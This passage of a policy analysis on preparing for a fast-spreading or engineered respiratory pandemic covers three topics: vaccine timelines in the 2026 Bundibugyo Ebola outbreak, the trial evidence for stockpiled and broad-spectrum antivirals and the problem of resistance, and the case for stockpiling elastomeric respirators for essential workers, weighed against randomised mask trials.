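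UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Existing Ebola vaccine generates immune response to virus driving current DRC outbreak* (2026) describes a study of nearly 1,100 vaccinated people in the DRC. In Beni, in the east, 52% had antibodies that reacted to Bundibugyo three weeks after vaccination, and reactivity stayed above its starting level for five years. In Mbandaka, in the west, vaccination made little difference to reactivity. The researchers suspect that people around Beni had been exposed to related viruses before, so the vaccine may have boosted an existing immunity that other populations lack.

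None of these studies could show whether the antibodies prevent illness, because nobody knows what level is enough. At the end of July, WHO's advisers reviewed new experiments in which researchers had infected vaccinated monkeys and ferrets, then recommended moving Ervebo straight into a Phase 3 trial, according to a WHO (2026) meeting report. A month later, in its emergency guidance, WHO (2026) still considered the evidence too weak to tell whether Ervebo gives people useful protection, and advised using it only in research.

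Some doctors disagreed with this caution. Boghuma Titanji, quoted by CIDRAP, argued that health officials rarely have perfect evidence in an outbreak and that people also die while officials wait. The case for a trial is that an ineffective vaccine can give people false confidence and use up scarce staff, and that without a comparison group, officials may never learn whether the vaccine helped. Both arguments would apply in a fast pandemic, with far higher stakes. If regulators hesitated to infer protection from antibodies for a vaccine already licensed against a closely related virus, they would have even less evidence to go on with a new virus. They might still accept the risk of using an unproven vaccine if waiting meant millions of deaths.

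### What carries over to an engineered respiratory virus

Several of the difficulties were local. A rare virus in a remote province attracts little investment before an outbreak and still too little during one, whereas a respiratory pandemic would reach rich countries, whose governments would find money quickly, as they did in 2020. Manufacturers could also run trials in peaceful cities with well-equipped hospitals, and they wouldn't need lists of contacts to find volunteers at risk.

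In other respects, responders to the Bundibugyo outbreak had an unusually easy task. Researchers had known about the virus since 2007 and could draw on more than a decade of work on its relatives, including vaccine designs and survivors' blood, which might not exist for an engineered virus. Bundibugyo also spreads slowly enough for isolation and contact tracing to hold it roughly steady. Those measures would be much less effective against a respiratory virus that spreads before symptoms appear.

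The difference in speed matters most. In the calculation for a virus whose infections double every seven days, with an R0 of 3 and no restrictions, 84% of the world is infected by day 190. In the DRC, the first at-risk person to receive a matched vaccine got it a week later than that, in a trial.

Removing the local obstacles would help, but probably not enough to meet the 100-day goal. If an efficacy trial had started in 2020 on the day of Moderna's first trial dose, with no pause to look at safety data, authorisation would still have taken 193 days: 65 before that dose, 105 for a trial as long as Pfizer's, and 23 until British authorisation. A faster epidemic would shorten the trial, since more volunteers would catch the disease each week. But a trial can only finish quickly when infections are already common, and by then the vaccine has lost much of its value.

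Getting from 193 days to 100 would require regulators to authorise a vaccine without waiting for efficacy results. The delays with animal tests, samples and antibody measurements would then matter more, because regulators would have to rely on those data instead. None of these delays depends on the war in eastern Congo, and they could well be longer for a virus that nobody has studied.

### Vaccine readiness at the end of 2026

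CEPI credits the fast start against Bundibugyo to two "warm-ready" platforms, the Serum Institute's version of ChAdOx1 and Moderna's messenger RNA, which already had factories, safety data and partnerships. It warns that other platforms are less prepared and that nobody should assume the same readiness for the next threat.

The United States has withdrawn much of its support for mRNA vaccines since 2025. On 5 August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the federal agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, had been funding them. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and promised money for other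 vaccine platforms.

His argument has some force if the aim is to stop transmission, but much less if the aim is to limit deaths. Protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months and new variants weakened it further, but protection against severe disease lasted longer. The technology's main attraction in an emergency is its speed, whereas manufacturers of whole-virus vaccines, which the department favours, must grow the virus before they can inactivate it.

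Other funders have filled part of the gap. In May 2025, the department had already cancelled about $766 million in awards to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines. That December, CEPI agreed to provide up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's vaccine against H5 influenza, the group that includes the bird flu strain H5N1. CEPI has also committed up to $58.5 million to the company's Bundibugyo vaccine, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak*. The US State Department is among the backers of CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, so some American support for work that includes mRNA vaccines continues. These sums pay for individual products and don't replace a large government customer that keeps factories and trial teams busy between emergencies.

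Vaccine makers are better prepared for influenza than for any other pandemic threat. They produce a new seasonal vaccine every year, and regulators can approve a new strain as an update to an existing product, without another efficacy trial. Even so, they were too slow in the last influenza pandemic. WHO declared an emergency over a new H1N1 strain on 25 April 2009. The US regulator approved the first vaccines on 15 September, day 143, and Americans began to receive them on 5 October, day 163. The autumn wave peaked later that month, before most of the doses had arrived. Many manufacturers still grow influenza vaccine in chicken eggs, which takes months.

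Governments also stockpile some H5N1 vaccine. The United States ordered enough finished doses to have about 10 million by early 2025. At two doses per person, they would cover 5 million people, or about 1.5% of the population. The stockpile could protect some health workers while factories made more, if the pandemic strain were similar to the one the vaccine targets.

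## Antivirals stockpiled before the virus is known

Developers can't make a matched vaccine until the virus has been identified, but a stockpiled drug could reach patients in the first week of an outbreak. Designing a new drug can take longer than making a vaccine. Pfizer's chemists developed the COVID-19 pill Paxlovid from a compound they had made against the first SARS virus, but the US regulator authorised it only in December 2021, a year after the first vaccines.

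A stockpiled drug helps only if it happens to work against the new virus. Trials against the virus a drug was designed for show how much a well-matched antiviral can do. Results have been more mixed when doctors have tried drugs on other viruses.

### How antivirals work, and why few are broad

A virus can't reproduce by itself. It enters a cell, uses the cell's machinery to make copies of its genes and proteins, and releases particles that infect other cells. An antiviral blocks one of these steps.

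Many antivirals act on the polymerase, the enzyme that copies the virus's genes. Some of them, the nucleoside analogues, resemble the building blocks of genetic material so closely that the polymerase adds them to the new copy. Remdesivir then stalls the copying, while molnupiravir causes so many errors that the new viruses don't work. Other drugs, such as Paxlovid, block the protease, an enzyme that cuts a long chain of viral protein into working parts. Doctors most often treat influenza with oseltamivir (Tamiflu), which blocks neuraminidase, the enzyme that frees new virus particles from the cell's surface.

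A potent drug fits its target closely, usually by exploiting details that other viruses lack. A drug that targets the enzymes of many viruses can use only the features they share, so it tends to bind less tightly. Doctors then have to give more of it, which raises the risk of side effects. Nucleoside analogues are among the best candidates for a broad drug because they target polymerases, which are more alike across viral families than most viral proteins are.

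In March 2024, the British government's chief scientific adviser asked a group of experts whether broad-spectrum antivirals exist. According to the meeting notes, *Broad-spectrum antivirals* (2024), the broadest approved drugs work against three or four viral families at most. The term "broad-spectrum" in the notes also covers drugs that work against two viruses in the same family. A broad-spectrum drug can therefore be ineffective against most of the viruses that could cause a pandemic.

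Researchers can also design drugs that target something in the patient's own cells that many viruses need. Such drugs could work against a much wider range of viruses, but they can be toxic because healthy cells often need the same thing. About 90% of the antivirals that the US regulator has approved target the virus itself. Interferons, which switch on the body's general defences against viruses, are among the few exceptions.

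Some treatments limit the damage from the immune response instead of attacking the virus. The cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators from 41% to 29% in a large British trial in 2020. Doctors could try it against a new virus on the first day, but they would have to check that it helped, because steroids can weaken the body's defences.

### Early treatment and prevention

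Antivirals work best when taken early, because in most acute respiratory infections the virus multiplies fastest in the first few days. Much of the later harm comes from inflammation and tissue damage, which a drug that stops the virus from multiplying can't reverse.

Gilead had developed remdesivir before COVID-19 existed. In WHO's Solidarity trial, 14.5% of hospital patients who received it died, compared with 15.6% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. A smaller trial tested it in high-risk people who were still at home and had been ill for a week or less. Of those who received it, 0.7% later needed hospital care, compared with 5.3% of those on placebo. An existing drug can therefore work well against a new virus. But this treatment required an intravenous drip on three consecutive days, which no health system could offer to millions of people at once.

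Early treatment also depends on early diagnosis, and in Europe in the spring of 2020 diagnosis often came days late. Until a test is widely available, doctors would have to treat everyone with the right symptoms, and some of the stockpile would go to people with other illnesses.

Treating sick people with an antiviral mainly lowers the infection fatality rate. It lowers R only if patients become less contagious, and they may already have infected others by the time they take the drug. Post-exposure prevention, in which people take the drug just after contact with a patient, can prevent both deaths and onward transmission, but only among contacts found in time. A long-acting preventive works more like a temporary vaccine. People take it before exposure, so it can lower R without contact tracing, but nearly everybody needs a dose.

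The table gives results from a recent placebo-controlled trial of each approach.

| Drug | Who took it | Outcome | With the drug | With placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baloxavir | Influenza patients, within 48 hours of their first symptoms | Household contacts infected by day 5 | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Ensitrelvir | Household contacts, within 72 hours of a COVID-19 patient's first symptoms | Contacts ill with COVID-19 by day 10 | 2.9% | 9.0% |
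| Ensitrelvir | The same contacts | Contacts infected by day 10, with or without symptoms | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| CD388, highest dose | Healthy adults, at the start of the influenza season | People ill with influenza within 24 weeks | 0.7% | 2.8% |

### Baloxavir and the spread of influenza at home

Baloxavir is a single-dose influenza drug that blocks part of the viral polymerase. *Antiviral Drugs in Influenza* describes an earlier trial in which patients who took it within 48 hours of falling ill felt better after 54 hours, compared with 80 hours on placebo. *Efficacy of Baloxavir Treatment* (Monto, Kuhlbusch and colleagues, 2025) reports CENTERSTONE, the trial in the table, which tested whether treating patients also protects the people they live with. The researchers gave baloxavir or placebo to 1,457 patients in 15 countries, then tested their household contacts for the same type of influenza.

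Treatment reduced transmission by 29%, with a confidence interval from 12% to 45%. The reduction in contacts who caught the virus and had symptoms was 24%, which could have been due to chance. Roche, which makes the drug, sponsored the trial and helped design and analyze it.

The effect on a whole epidemic would probably be smaller than 29% even if every patient got the drug in time. The researchers excluded households where anyone else was already infected, so their figure leaves out any infections that patients passed on before they enrolled. The trial also can't show whether baloxavir prevents deaths, because it excluded patients at high risk of complications.

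Monto and colleagues cite a modelling study which predicted that treating 30% of influenza patients within 48 hours could reduce the number of cases by 38%. Baloxavir cuts transmission from the people who take it by 29%, so treating 30% of patients would cut overall transmission by only about 9%. Under the final-size equation, a 9% cut could still reduce cases by about as much as the study predicted if R0 is low. With an R0 of 1.25, it lowers the share of people infected from 37% to about 24%, a fall of more than a third. With an R0 of 3, it lowers the share only from 94% to 92%. Baloxavir could therefore be very useful against a virus that barely spreads, but would hardly change the number of infections from one that spreads easily.

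### Ensitrelvir after exposure to COVID-19

Ensitrelvir is a protease inhibitor that the Japanese company Shionogi developed against the COVID-19 virus. *Ensitrelvir COVID-19 Post-exposure Prophylaxis in Household Contacts* (Hayden, Shinkai and colleagues, 2026) reports the Shionogi-sponsored SCORPIO-PEP trial, in which 2,387 household contacts took either the drug or a placebo for five days. Among the 2,041 who were not yet infected at the start, ensitrelvir reduced illness by 67% but infection by only 34%. Many of the people it helped still caught the virus but had no lasting symptoms. The effect on illness matters more for patients, but the effect on infection is a better guide to how much the drug would lower R.

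Nobody in either group died or went to hospital with COVID-19, so an effect on deaths is plausible but unproven. More than 98% of participants also had antibodies from vaccination or earlier infection. The drug may do less for people without prior immunity, who would be almost everyone in a new pandemic.

This trial may have succeeded where others failed because people started the drug sooner. Earlier trials of Paxlovid and molnupiravir in exposed people found reductions in illness of only about 24% to 36%, all of which could have been chance. Those trials let people start as late as 96 to 120 hours after the patient fell ill, compared with 72 hours in this one. Hayden and colleagues list this among several possible reasons, along with differences in how each trial defined illness. In their own trial, protection also seemed stronger when contacts started within 48 hours.

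Many people have to take an antiviral after exposure for each illness it prevents. On the trial's figures, about 16 contacts have to take ensitrelvir to prevent one illness, and about 13 to prevent one infection. Those numbers would be lower for a virus that infects a larger share of contacts, but there would also be more contacts to treat. Japan has approved the drug for treating COVID-19, and in May 2026 the US regulator was still reviewing it for use after exposure, as Patient Care Online (2026) reported.

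### CD388, an influenza preventive that lasts for months

CD388 combines several copies of zanamivir, an older neuraminidase inhibitor, with a piece of a human antibody that stays in the blood for a long time. One injection could protect someone for a whole influenza season. Because the drug itself blocks the virus, it should also protect people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines.

The results so far come from a Phase 2b trial in 5,071 healthy, unvaccinated adults. CIDRAP's *Experimental flu drug may protect better than flu vaccines, company data show* described them before any journal had reviewed them. Rhee (2025), in *MSD’s Respiratory Virus Programs*, reports that 8 of 1,187 people on the highest dose had influenza, compared with 33 of 1,172 on placebo. That is a 76% reduction, but with so few cases the true value could be anywhere from 49% to 90%. The two lower doses reduced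 illness by 58% and 61%.

In the trial, CD388 prevented 76% of illnesses. If it prevented the same share of infections and everyone took it, transmission would fall by a factor of about four, enough to stop a virus with an R0 of 3. If it prevents infection only half as well as it prevents illness, as ensitrelvir did, transmission would still fall, but by a factor of 1.6, unless people who catch the virus despite the drug are also less contagious. Manufacturers would also have to produce an injection for every person every few months, and nobody has made CD388 at close to that scale.

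Merck has bought Cidara, which developed CD388, and renamed the drug MK-1406 (Merck, 2026). A Phase 3 trial in about 7,500 people at higher risk of complications began in September 2025, with a listed completion date of 31 January 2027 (FDAAA TrialsTracker, *NCT07159763*). Rhee presents laboratory tests in which the drug also worked against H5N1 and H7N9, two bird influenza strains with pandemic potential. It therefore works against a fairly broad range of influenza strains, but not against viruses without neuraminidase, such as the one that causes COVID-19.

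### Tecovirimat, a stockpiled drug that disappointed

Governments bought tecovirimat in case someone released smallpox. The drug blocks a protein that smallpox and its relatives need to spread from cell to cell. Smallpox no longer exists as a disease, so researchers can't test the drug on patients. The US regulator approved it in 2018 under a rule that accepts animal evidence when human trials are impossible. *From neglected to notoriety*, a review of mpox research, lists the evidence as animal studies, including four in monkeys given otherwise lethal infections, and safety data from 359 healthy adults. *Monkeypox*, another review, reports that at least 90% of treated animals survived, though treatment prevented fewer deaths when it began late.

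Mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022, and researchers could finally test tecovirimat in sick people. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* summarises four placebo-controlled trials, all negative. One of them, PALM007, enrolled 597 patients in the DRC with clade I mpox, the generally deadlier type. The drug did not heal their lesions faster or reduce deaths.

*Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the STOMP trial, which tested tecovirimat on adults with clade II mpox, the type behind the 2022 outbreak. The researchers gave 275 people the drug and 137 a placebo for 14 days. Offit notes in *Does tecovirimat treat mpox* that an estimated 83% recovered with the drug and 84% with the placebo. The drug also didn't reduce pain or clear the virus faster than the placebo.

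Higashi-Kuwata, Kato and colleagues found in *Tecovirimat is active against various MPXV strains* that the drug works against several strains of the mpox virus in the laboratory, so a lack of activity against the virus doesn't explain its failure. Timing is a more likely explanation. Researchers know when an animal was infected and can start treatment soon afterwards, but patients usually see a doctor once they have lesions, when the virus has already spread through the body. *Monkeypox Virus*, a third review, mentions secondary analyses in which patients treated early may have benefited, but later trials often can't confirm the patterns found in such analyses.

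Tecovirimat might still save lives in a smallpox outbreak, even though it didn't detectably speed healing in the mpox trials. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, while most patients in the mpox trials would have recovered anyway, which left little room for any drug to help. But the trials show that nearly all monkeys treated with a drug can survive and people can still get no detectable benefit from it, even against a virus closely related to the intended target. A government choosing what to stockpile against an unknown virus would have even less evidence, perhaps only laboratory tests on distantly related viruses.

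A drug approved for one member of a viral family may not work against another, even in a dish. The US regulator approved brincidofovir for smallpox in 2021, but Higashi-Kuwata and colleagues detected no specific activity against the mpox virus in their laboratory tests.

### Treatments in the Bundibugyo outbreak

Doctors in the DRC faced the same problem in 2026, when an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease began and no regulator had approved a treatment for it. Two antibody treatments existed for Ebola virus. In a Congolese trial during the 2018 to 2020 outbreak, about 35% of patients given either one died, compared with 50% on an older antibody mixture and 53% on remdesivir. The US regulator approved the two treatments only for Ebola virus, because their makers had not shown that they work against related viruses.

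Researchers had already made a broader candidate called MBP134, a mixture of two antibodies that target shared parts of the surface proteins of several Ebola-type viruses. It had protected monkeys against both Bundibugyo virus and Ebola virus. Tecovirimat is a reason for some caution about animal results, but MBP134 has better support than animal data alone, because its antibodies work in the same general way as the two that saved lives in the DRC.

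A treatment trial began in July. Such trials are easier to start than vaccine trials because the patients are already in treatment centres and researchers need only a few weeks to learn who survived. The drugs had no visible effect on the outbreak as a whole, whatever they did for the patients who received them. The DRC had confirmed about 48 deaths for every 100 confirmed cases by late August, and about 50 for every 100 cases it confirmed after that. These ratios are crude, since many people died before reaching a treatment centre and the authorities missed many mild cases, and they can't show whether any drug works. But a drug can't lower a national death toll much if it reaches few patients or reaches them late.

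### What is in development and in storage

Few antivirals are nearly ready for use against a new virus. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found that funding had fallen more steeply for treatments than for vaccines or tests. Most candidates are at an early stage, and few reach mid-stage trials. Several programmes have stopped, including those for favipiravir and remdesivir, two of the broader-acting polymerase inhibitors. The US government has also closed its Antiviral Drug Discovery centres, set up to find drugs against viruses with pandemic potential.

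The experts at the British meeting blamed money rather than gaps in the science. A company that develops a drug for a virus that may never appear has almost no customers apart from governments. The INTREPID Alliance, a group of seven drug companies that tracks antivirals in development, had found only a few by 2024. A new Therapeutics Development Coalition is supposed to share the costs and risks of early research, and the Secretariat suggested it begin with two viral families in 2026. The Coalition started with limited funding, and the Secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

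Fully stockpiling every promising drug may be unaffordable, so the experts proposed preparing a panel of drugs for each priority virus. Companies would complete safety trials at a range of doses in advance and keep enough of each drug to begin an efficacy trial at once. They would mass-produce a drug only after an outbreak had shown which one was needed. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget and would save a lot of time in a slow epidemic, but a virus whose cases double every three days would spread faster than the drug could be tested and manufactured.

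Governments rarely publish full inventories of their antivirals, so past purchases and targets are the best guide to what they hold. Stockpiles are largest for influenza. In its 2005 pandemic plan, the US aimed to stockpile 81 million courses, enough for about a quarter of its population, and Britain later aimed to hold enough for half of its people. Both bought mostly oseltamivir. Drugs expire, so current stocks may well fall short of those targets. For smallpox, the US government ordered about two million courses of tecovirimat in 2011, enough for fewer than 1% of Americans.

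Suppose the United States did have 81 million courses of a drug that halves the fatality rate, and a virus with an R0 of 3 infected 94% of its 340 million people. The stockpile would treat a quarter of the patients and, if doctors gave it out at random, prevent about 13% of deaths. Doctors could prevent many more if they knew which patients were most likely to die. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, so treating the oldest quarter of patients would have achieved most of the benefit of treating everyone. But the influenza of 1918 killed many healthy young adults, and the risk of death from an engineered pathogen might not depend on age at all.

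### Resistance, natural and deliberate

Viruses often make errors when they copy their genes, and some of those errors make them resistant to a drug. In CENTERSTONE, resistant influenza appeared in 15 of the 208 treated patients whose samples the researchers could compare, and in 4 of the 25 who were under twelve. In SCORPIO-PEP, mutations that can make ensitrelvir less effective appeared in 15% of the people who were already infected when they began taking it.

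So far there is little sign that these particular viruses spread. Monto and colleagues found no resistant virus in any household contact, and Hayden and colleagues found none of the mutations in people on placebo, including 101 who lived with patients taking the drug. *Investigating the transmission of baloxavir‐resistant influenza viruses from treated index patients* suggests that resistant influenza may spread less well than the ordinary kind, or may appear late in the illness, when patients are less contagious.

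But neither trial took place while most of a country was using one drug, and resistance doesn't always weaken a virus. From 2007, an oseltamivir-resistant form of seasonal H1N1 influenza spread around the world, including in many countries where few people had taken the drug. Within two years, almost all seasonal H1N1 viruses tested in the United States were resistant. Other mutations had apparently offset the weakening effect of resistance. If that virus had been a deadly pandemic strain, the stockpiles of oseltamivir would have been nearly useless against it.

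Giving two drugs together makes resistance less likely, because the virus then needs two changes at once. If one virus in a million can resist each drug, and the changes are independent, only one in a trillion can resist both. The experts at the British meeting recommended testing combinations from the start. A combination requires at least two drugs that work against the same virus, and for most viral families there isn't even one.

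Drug combinations also do little against an attacker who chooses a pathogen that none of the drugs affect. Most viral families are already outside the range of every stockpile, and antivirals don't work against bacteria. Governments could keep their purchases secret, but the companies that sell to them often announce large contracts to investors. Stockpiling more drugs would narrow the attacker's choice, but it would put an upper limit on deaths only if the drugs left no serious gap.

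Drugs that act on the patient's own cells should be the hardest to evade, because a mutation in the virus doesn't change the human protein that the drug targets. Even these drugs can fail if the virus can use a different human protein instead. Maraviroc, one of the few approved examples, blocks a receptor that HIV uses to enter cells, but it has no effect on strains that enter through a different receptor.

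## Respirator stockpiles for essential workers

A respirator stops particles whatever they carry, so unlike an antiviral, it doesn't have to suit the virus. Supporters of respirator stockpiles want governments to store masks for the workers who maintain electricity, water, food and hospital services, so that these workers can do their jobs while everyone else stays at home. The proposal is one part of a four-part defence plan. Supporters favour elastomeric respirators, which are rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. Most of these are half-masks, which cover the nose, mouth and chin.

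Respirators already exist and cost little. How much they would protect essential workers depends on how well they fit, how consistently workers wear them, and whether anyone has bought them before the outbreak.

### Filters and fit

A respirator filter is a mat of fibres with gaps much wider than the particles it catches. Large particles have too much momentum to follow the air around a fibre, so they hit it. Very small ones jitter as air molecules hit them, which makes them likely to touch a fibre and stick. Particles of about 0.3 micrometres are the hardest to catch because neither effect works well on them. Manufacturers often give the fibres an electric charge, which attracts particles of every size.

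US regulators certify an N95, the usual disposable respirator, if its filter stops at least 95% of test particles near the size that is hardest to filter. The P100 filters available for elastomeric respirators stop at least 99.97%.

A respirator's filter cleans only the air that passes through it. If 2% of each breath leaks in around the edge of a respirator with a P100 filter, the protection factor (the concentration of particles outside divided by the concentration inside) is about 49. If 10% leaks in, the factor is about 10. A better filter would hardly change either figure. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024), a meeting report from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, likewise attributes the advantage of elastomeric respirators over N95s to less leakage rather than better filters.

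The table compares the main types of respirator. The second column gives estimates that supporters of stockpiling use, and the third gives the protection factor that US workplace rules assign.

| Type | Estimated protection factor | Workplace factor | Price | Storage life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | below 10 | none | $0.05 to $0.10 | often 3 to 5 years |
| N95 | 10 to 100 | 10 | $0.50 to $1 | about 5 years |
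| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to 1,000 or more | 10 | $20 to $80 | mask 10 years, filters 5 |
| Powered respirator | about 10,000 | 25 to 1,000 | $600 to $2,500 | limited by the battery |

A powered respirator uses a fan to blow filtered air into a hood or mask, so most leaks let air out rather than in. Many models also work for people with beards, which break the seal of a tight mask.

The two estimates for elastomeric half-masks differ at least tenfold because one comes from a short fit test and the other describes protection at work. In the fit test, a person wears the mask for a few minutes while turning their head, bending and talking, and an instrument counts particles inside and outside it. To pass with a half-mask, they need a fit factor of at least 100. The workplace factor of 10 is the protection that nearly all trained and fit-tested workers should get over a working day, as they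 sweat, talk and adjust their straps. Most get more than 10, but a planner who assumes 100 for everyone is treating a good result in a short test as typical of months of use.

Some fit tests for N95s measure only leakage around the edge of the mask, not what passes through the filter. They count only very small particles, which the filter stops almost completely, so any inside the mask must have leaked around the edge. This is how a mask whose filter may let through 5% of some particles can achieve a fit factor above 100.

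### The case for reusable respirators

Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to keep society running range from 12 to 45 million. *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, gives a figure of about 50 million. The estimates vary partly because "essential" can mean only the workers needed to keep the power from failing within days, or everyone in health care, food and transport.

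Giving 50 million people one N95 a day for 150 days would take 7.5 billion N95s, which would cost $3.75 billion to $7.5 billion. Research by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, cited by Walker and colleagues, estimated that 58 million elastomeric respirators would last the essential workforce just as long, even with some loss and damage. These would cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion at the memo's price range of $20 to $40 each, and would take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s. One set of filters can last about six months if the air isn't dusty.

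Supporters have suggested two budgets: $2 billion for 40 million respirators at $50 each, or less than $500 million for 30 million, which requires a price below $17 each. That price is below the usual range, but a very large order should get a discount, and some overseas manufacturers claim to make respirators for less than $5. A buyer would have to check that respirators at that price seal properly. Neither budget lists replacement filters after five years, and delivering the respirators to workplaces would cost extra.

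Gryphon Scientific also recommended that a tenth of the stockpile be powered respirators, for people who can't wear a tight-fitting mask. For 50 million workers, that would be 5 million units costing $3 billion to $12.5 billion, probably more than all the elastomeric masks. A stockpile without powered respirators would be cheaper, but it would leave some workers unprotected or require them to shave.

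Staff seem willing to use elastomeric respirators. In a 2021 survey cited by Walker and colleagues, about half of healthcare workers preferred elastomeric or powered respirators to N95s. The most common complaint about elastomeric respirators was difficulty communicating.

### Testing the 10,000-fold claim

If an infected person's mask releases only a hundredth of the particles they breathe out, and another person's mask lets in only a hundredth of those, exposure falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Supporters argue that this might stop even the most contagious pathogen, because there is a limit to how many particles a person can exhale. However, several of the calculation's assumptions are doubtful.

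Many elastomeric respirators have a valve that releases exhaled air unfiltered, so they protect the wearer but do much less for others. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the newest models filter air in both directions. However, a fit test measures only inward leakage. Breathing out raises the pressure inside the mask and can push its edge away from the face, so even these models may protect others less than they protect the wearer.

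Fit is harder to guarantee in an emergency. If a fit test takes 15 minutes, testing 30 million people takes 7.5 million hours, or about three months for 10,000 testers working eight hours a day. Most workers would probably have to rely on instructions and a quick check of the seal. If a respirator reduces both the virus its wearer inhales and the virus its wearer exhales by a factor of 10, exposure between two wearers falls 100-fold.

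Time without a mask matters even more. The table shows how much masks reduce exposure for two people who share a room for an eight-hour shift and take their masks off there at the same time, for instance to eat.

| Performance of both masks | Never off | Off for 5 minutes | Off for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 100 in both directions | 10,000-fold | 95-fold | 16-fold |
| Factor of 10 in both directions | 100-fold | 49-fold | 14-fold |
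| Factor of 10 inward, half of exhaled particles escape | 20-fold | 17-fold | 9-fold |

If workers share a half-hour lunch without masks, masks that work ten times better for both breathing in and breathing out raise overall protection only from 14-fold to 16-fold. Letting workers eat outdoors or alone would protect them far more than better masks would.

Infections can also fall by a smaller share than exposure does. Suppose each inhaled particle of a pathogen has the same small, independent chance of causing infection, and an unprotected worker inhales enough particles for ten of them to do so on average. That worker almost certainly becomes infected. Cutting exposure tenfold lowers the chance of infection to 63%, and cutting it a hundredfold lowers the chance to about 10%. Against a pathogen that people shed in large amounts, the first tenfold cut may therefore prevent surprisingly few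 infections.

People can't sleep in respirators every night, so the virus will spread within homes. This need not sustain an epidemic, because a household soon runs out of people to infect, so transmission between households matters more. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four people outside the home, and each infected household ends up with three cases. The household then causes 12 infections elsewhere, and the epidemic shrinks only if people cut transmission outside the home more than 12-fold. Much of that reduction would come from staying at home, and the rest would have to come from respirators worn by those who still go out.

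### What the trials found

No large trial has tested how well elastomeric respirators protect against a deadly disease when everyone in a workplace wears them constantly. Researchers have mostly compared N95s with surgical masks in hospitals and clinics, or compared advising the public to wear masks with giving no such advice. The table lists six of the larger or better-known randomised trials, starting with the three among healthcare staff.

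| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2013 | 1,669 hospital staff | N95 all shift or surgical mask all shift | Respiratory illness | 7.2% or 17.1% |
| United States, 2019 | 2,862 clinic and hospital staff | N95 or surgical mask near patients with respiratory illness | Confirmed influenza per season | 8.2% or 7.2% |
| Canada, Israel, Pakistan and Egypt, 2022 | 1,009 healthcare workers | N95 or surgical mask when caring for COVID-19 patients | Confirmed COVID-19 | 9.3% or 10.5% |
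| Denmark, 2020 | 6,024 adults | Advice to wear surgical masks outside the home or no advice | COVID-19 infection within a month | 1.8% or 2.1% |
| Bangladesh, 2022 | About 342,000 adults in 600 villages | Free masks and promotion or neither | Symptoms with antibodies to the COVID-19 virus | 0.68% or 0.76% |
| Norway, 2024 | 4,647 adults | Request to wear surgical masks in public for 14 days or no request | Self-reported respiratory symptoms | 8.9% or 12.2% |

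The Beijing result is weaker than it looks, because "respiratory illness" was a broad category and the difference in laboratory-confirmed viral infections was small enough to be due to chance. A third group in the trial wore N95s only for high-risk tasks, and 11.8% of them fell ill, compared with 7.2% of those who wore N95s all shift, which suggests that constant use matters.

In Bangladesh, the campaign raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. The effect was clearer in villages given surgical masks than in those given cloth ones. In Denmark, only 46% of the mask group said they had worn the masks as recommended, and the result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The Norwegian participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, which may have exaggerated the benefit.

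A 2023 review by Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical trials, concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to influenza-like or COVID-like illness. Cochrane's editor-in-chief later objected to the popular summary that "masks don't work", saying that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses and that the results were inconclusive.

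Sceptics of respirators can point out that protection depends on how people use them. Healthcare workers have training, fit tests and a strong reason to be careful, yet N95s did no better than surgical masks in the US trial. The trial was large enough to rule out more than a small advantage for N95s as staff used them. Power-station workers with less training might do worse.

The more favourable reading is that these trials mostly measured how little people wore the masks and how often they caught the virus elsewhere. Suppose an N95 prevents 90% of infections while someone wears it and a surgical mask prevents 50%, but half of all infections happen at home or during breaks. The N95 group would have only 27% fewer infections than the surgical-mask group, a difference too small for the four-country trial to detect or rule out. Staff in the US trial had to wear their respirators only near patients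 with respiratory illness, so they may have caught most of their influenza from other people. Observational evidence also suggests that better masks can help a great deal in a dangerous workplace. When a Cambridge hospital switched staff on COVID-19 wards from surgical masks to FFP3 respirators, a European type with a better filter than an N95, most of the gap between their infection rate and that of other staff disappeared, though other changes on the wards could have contributed.

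Trials that advised people to wear masks during mild or moderate epidemics found weak effects, but they are poor evidence of how well a respirator protects someone who wears it all day because infection could kill them. Although fear would probably make people much more careful, some would still have a poor seal, and all would have to unmask to eat. The trials don't support assuming a 100-fold reduction per person. It is safer to plan for a reduction of about 10-fold for each wearer, with allowance for time unmasked.

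Frightened workers may also stay at home. The Federation of American Scientists cites a US pandemic plan that projects absenteeism of up to 40% in an extreme pandemic. Even if respirators did little to slow the epidemic, they could prevent deaths by making workers feel safe enough to come in and keep the water running.

### What happened to earlier stockpiles

The US government released about 85 million N95s from the Strategic National Stockpile, its reserve of emergency medical supplies, during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) attributes this partly to managers' priorities. They favored products that nobody sells commercially, such as treatments for anthrax, and tended to buy less of anything that hospitals could order for themselves. But hospitals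 held little stock either, because they relied on frequent deliveries, and much of the supply came from abroad.

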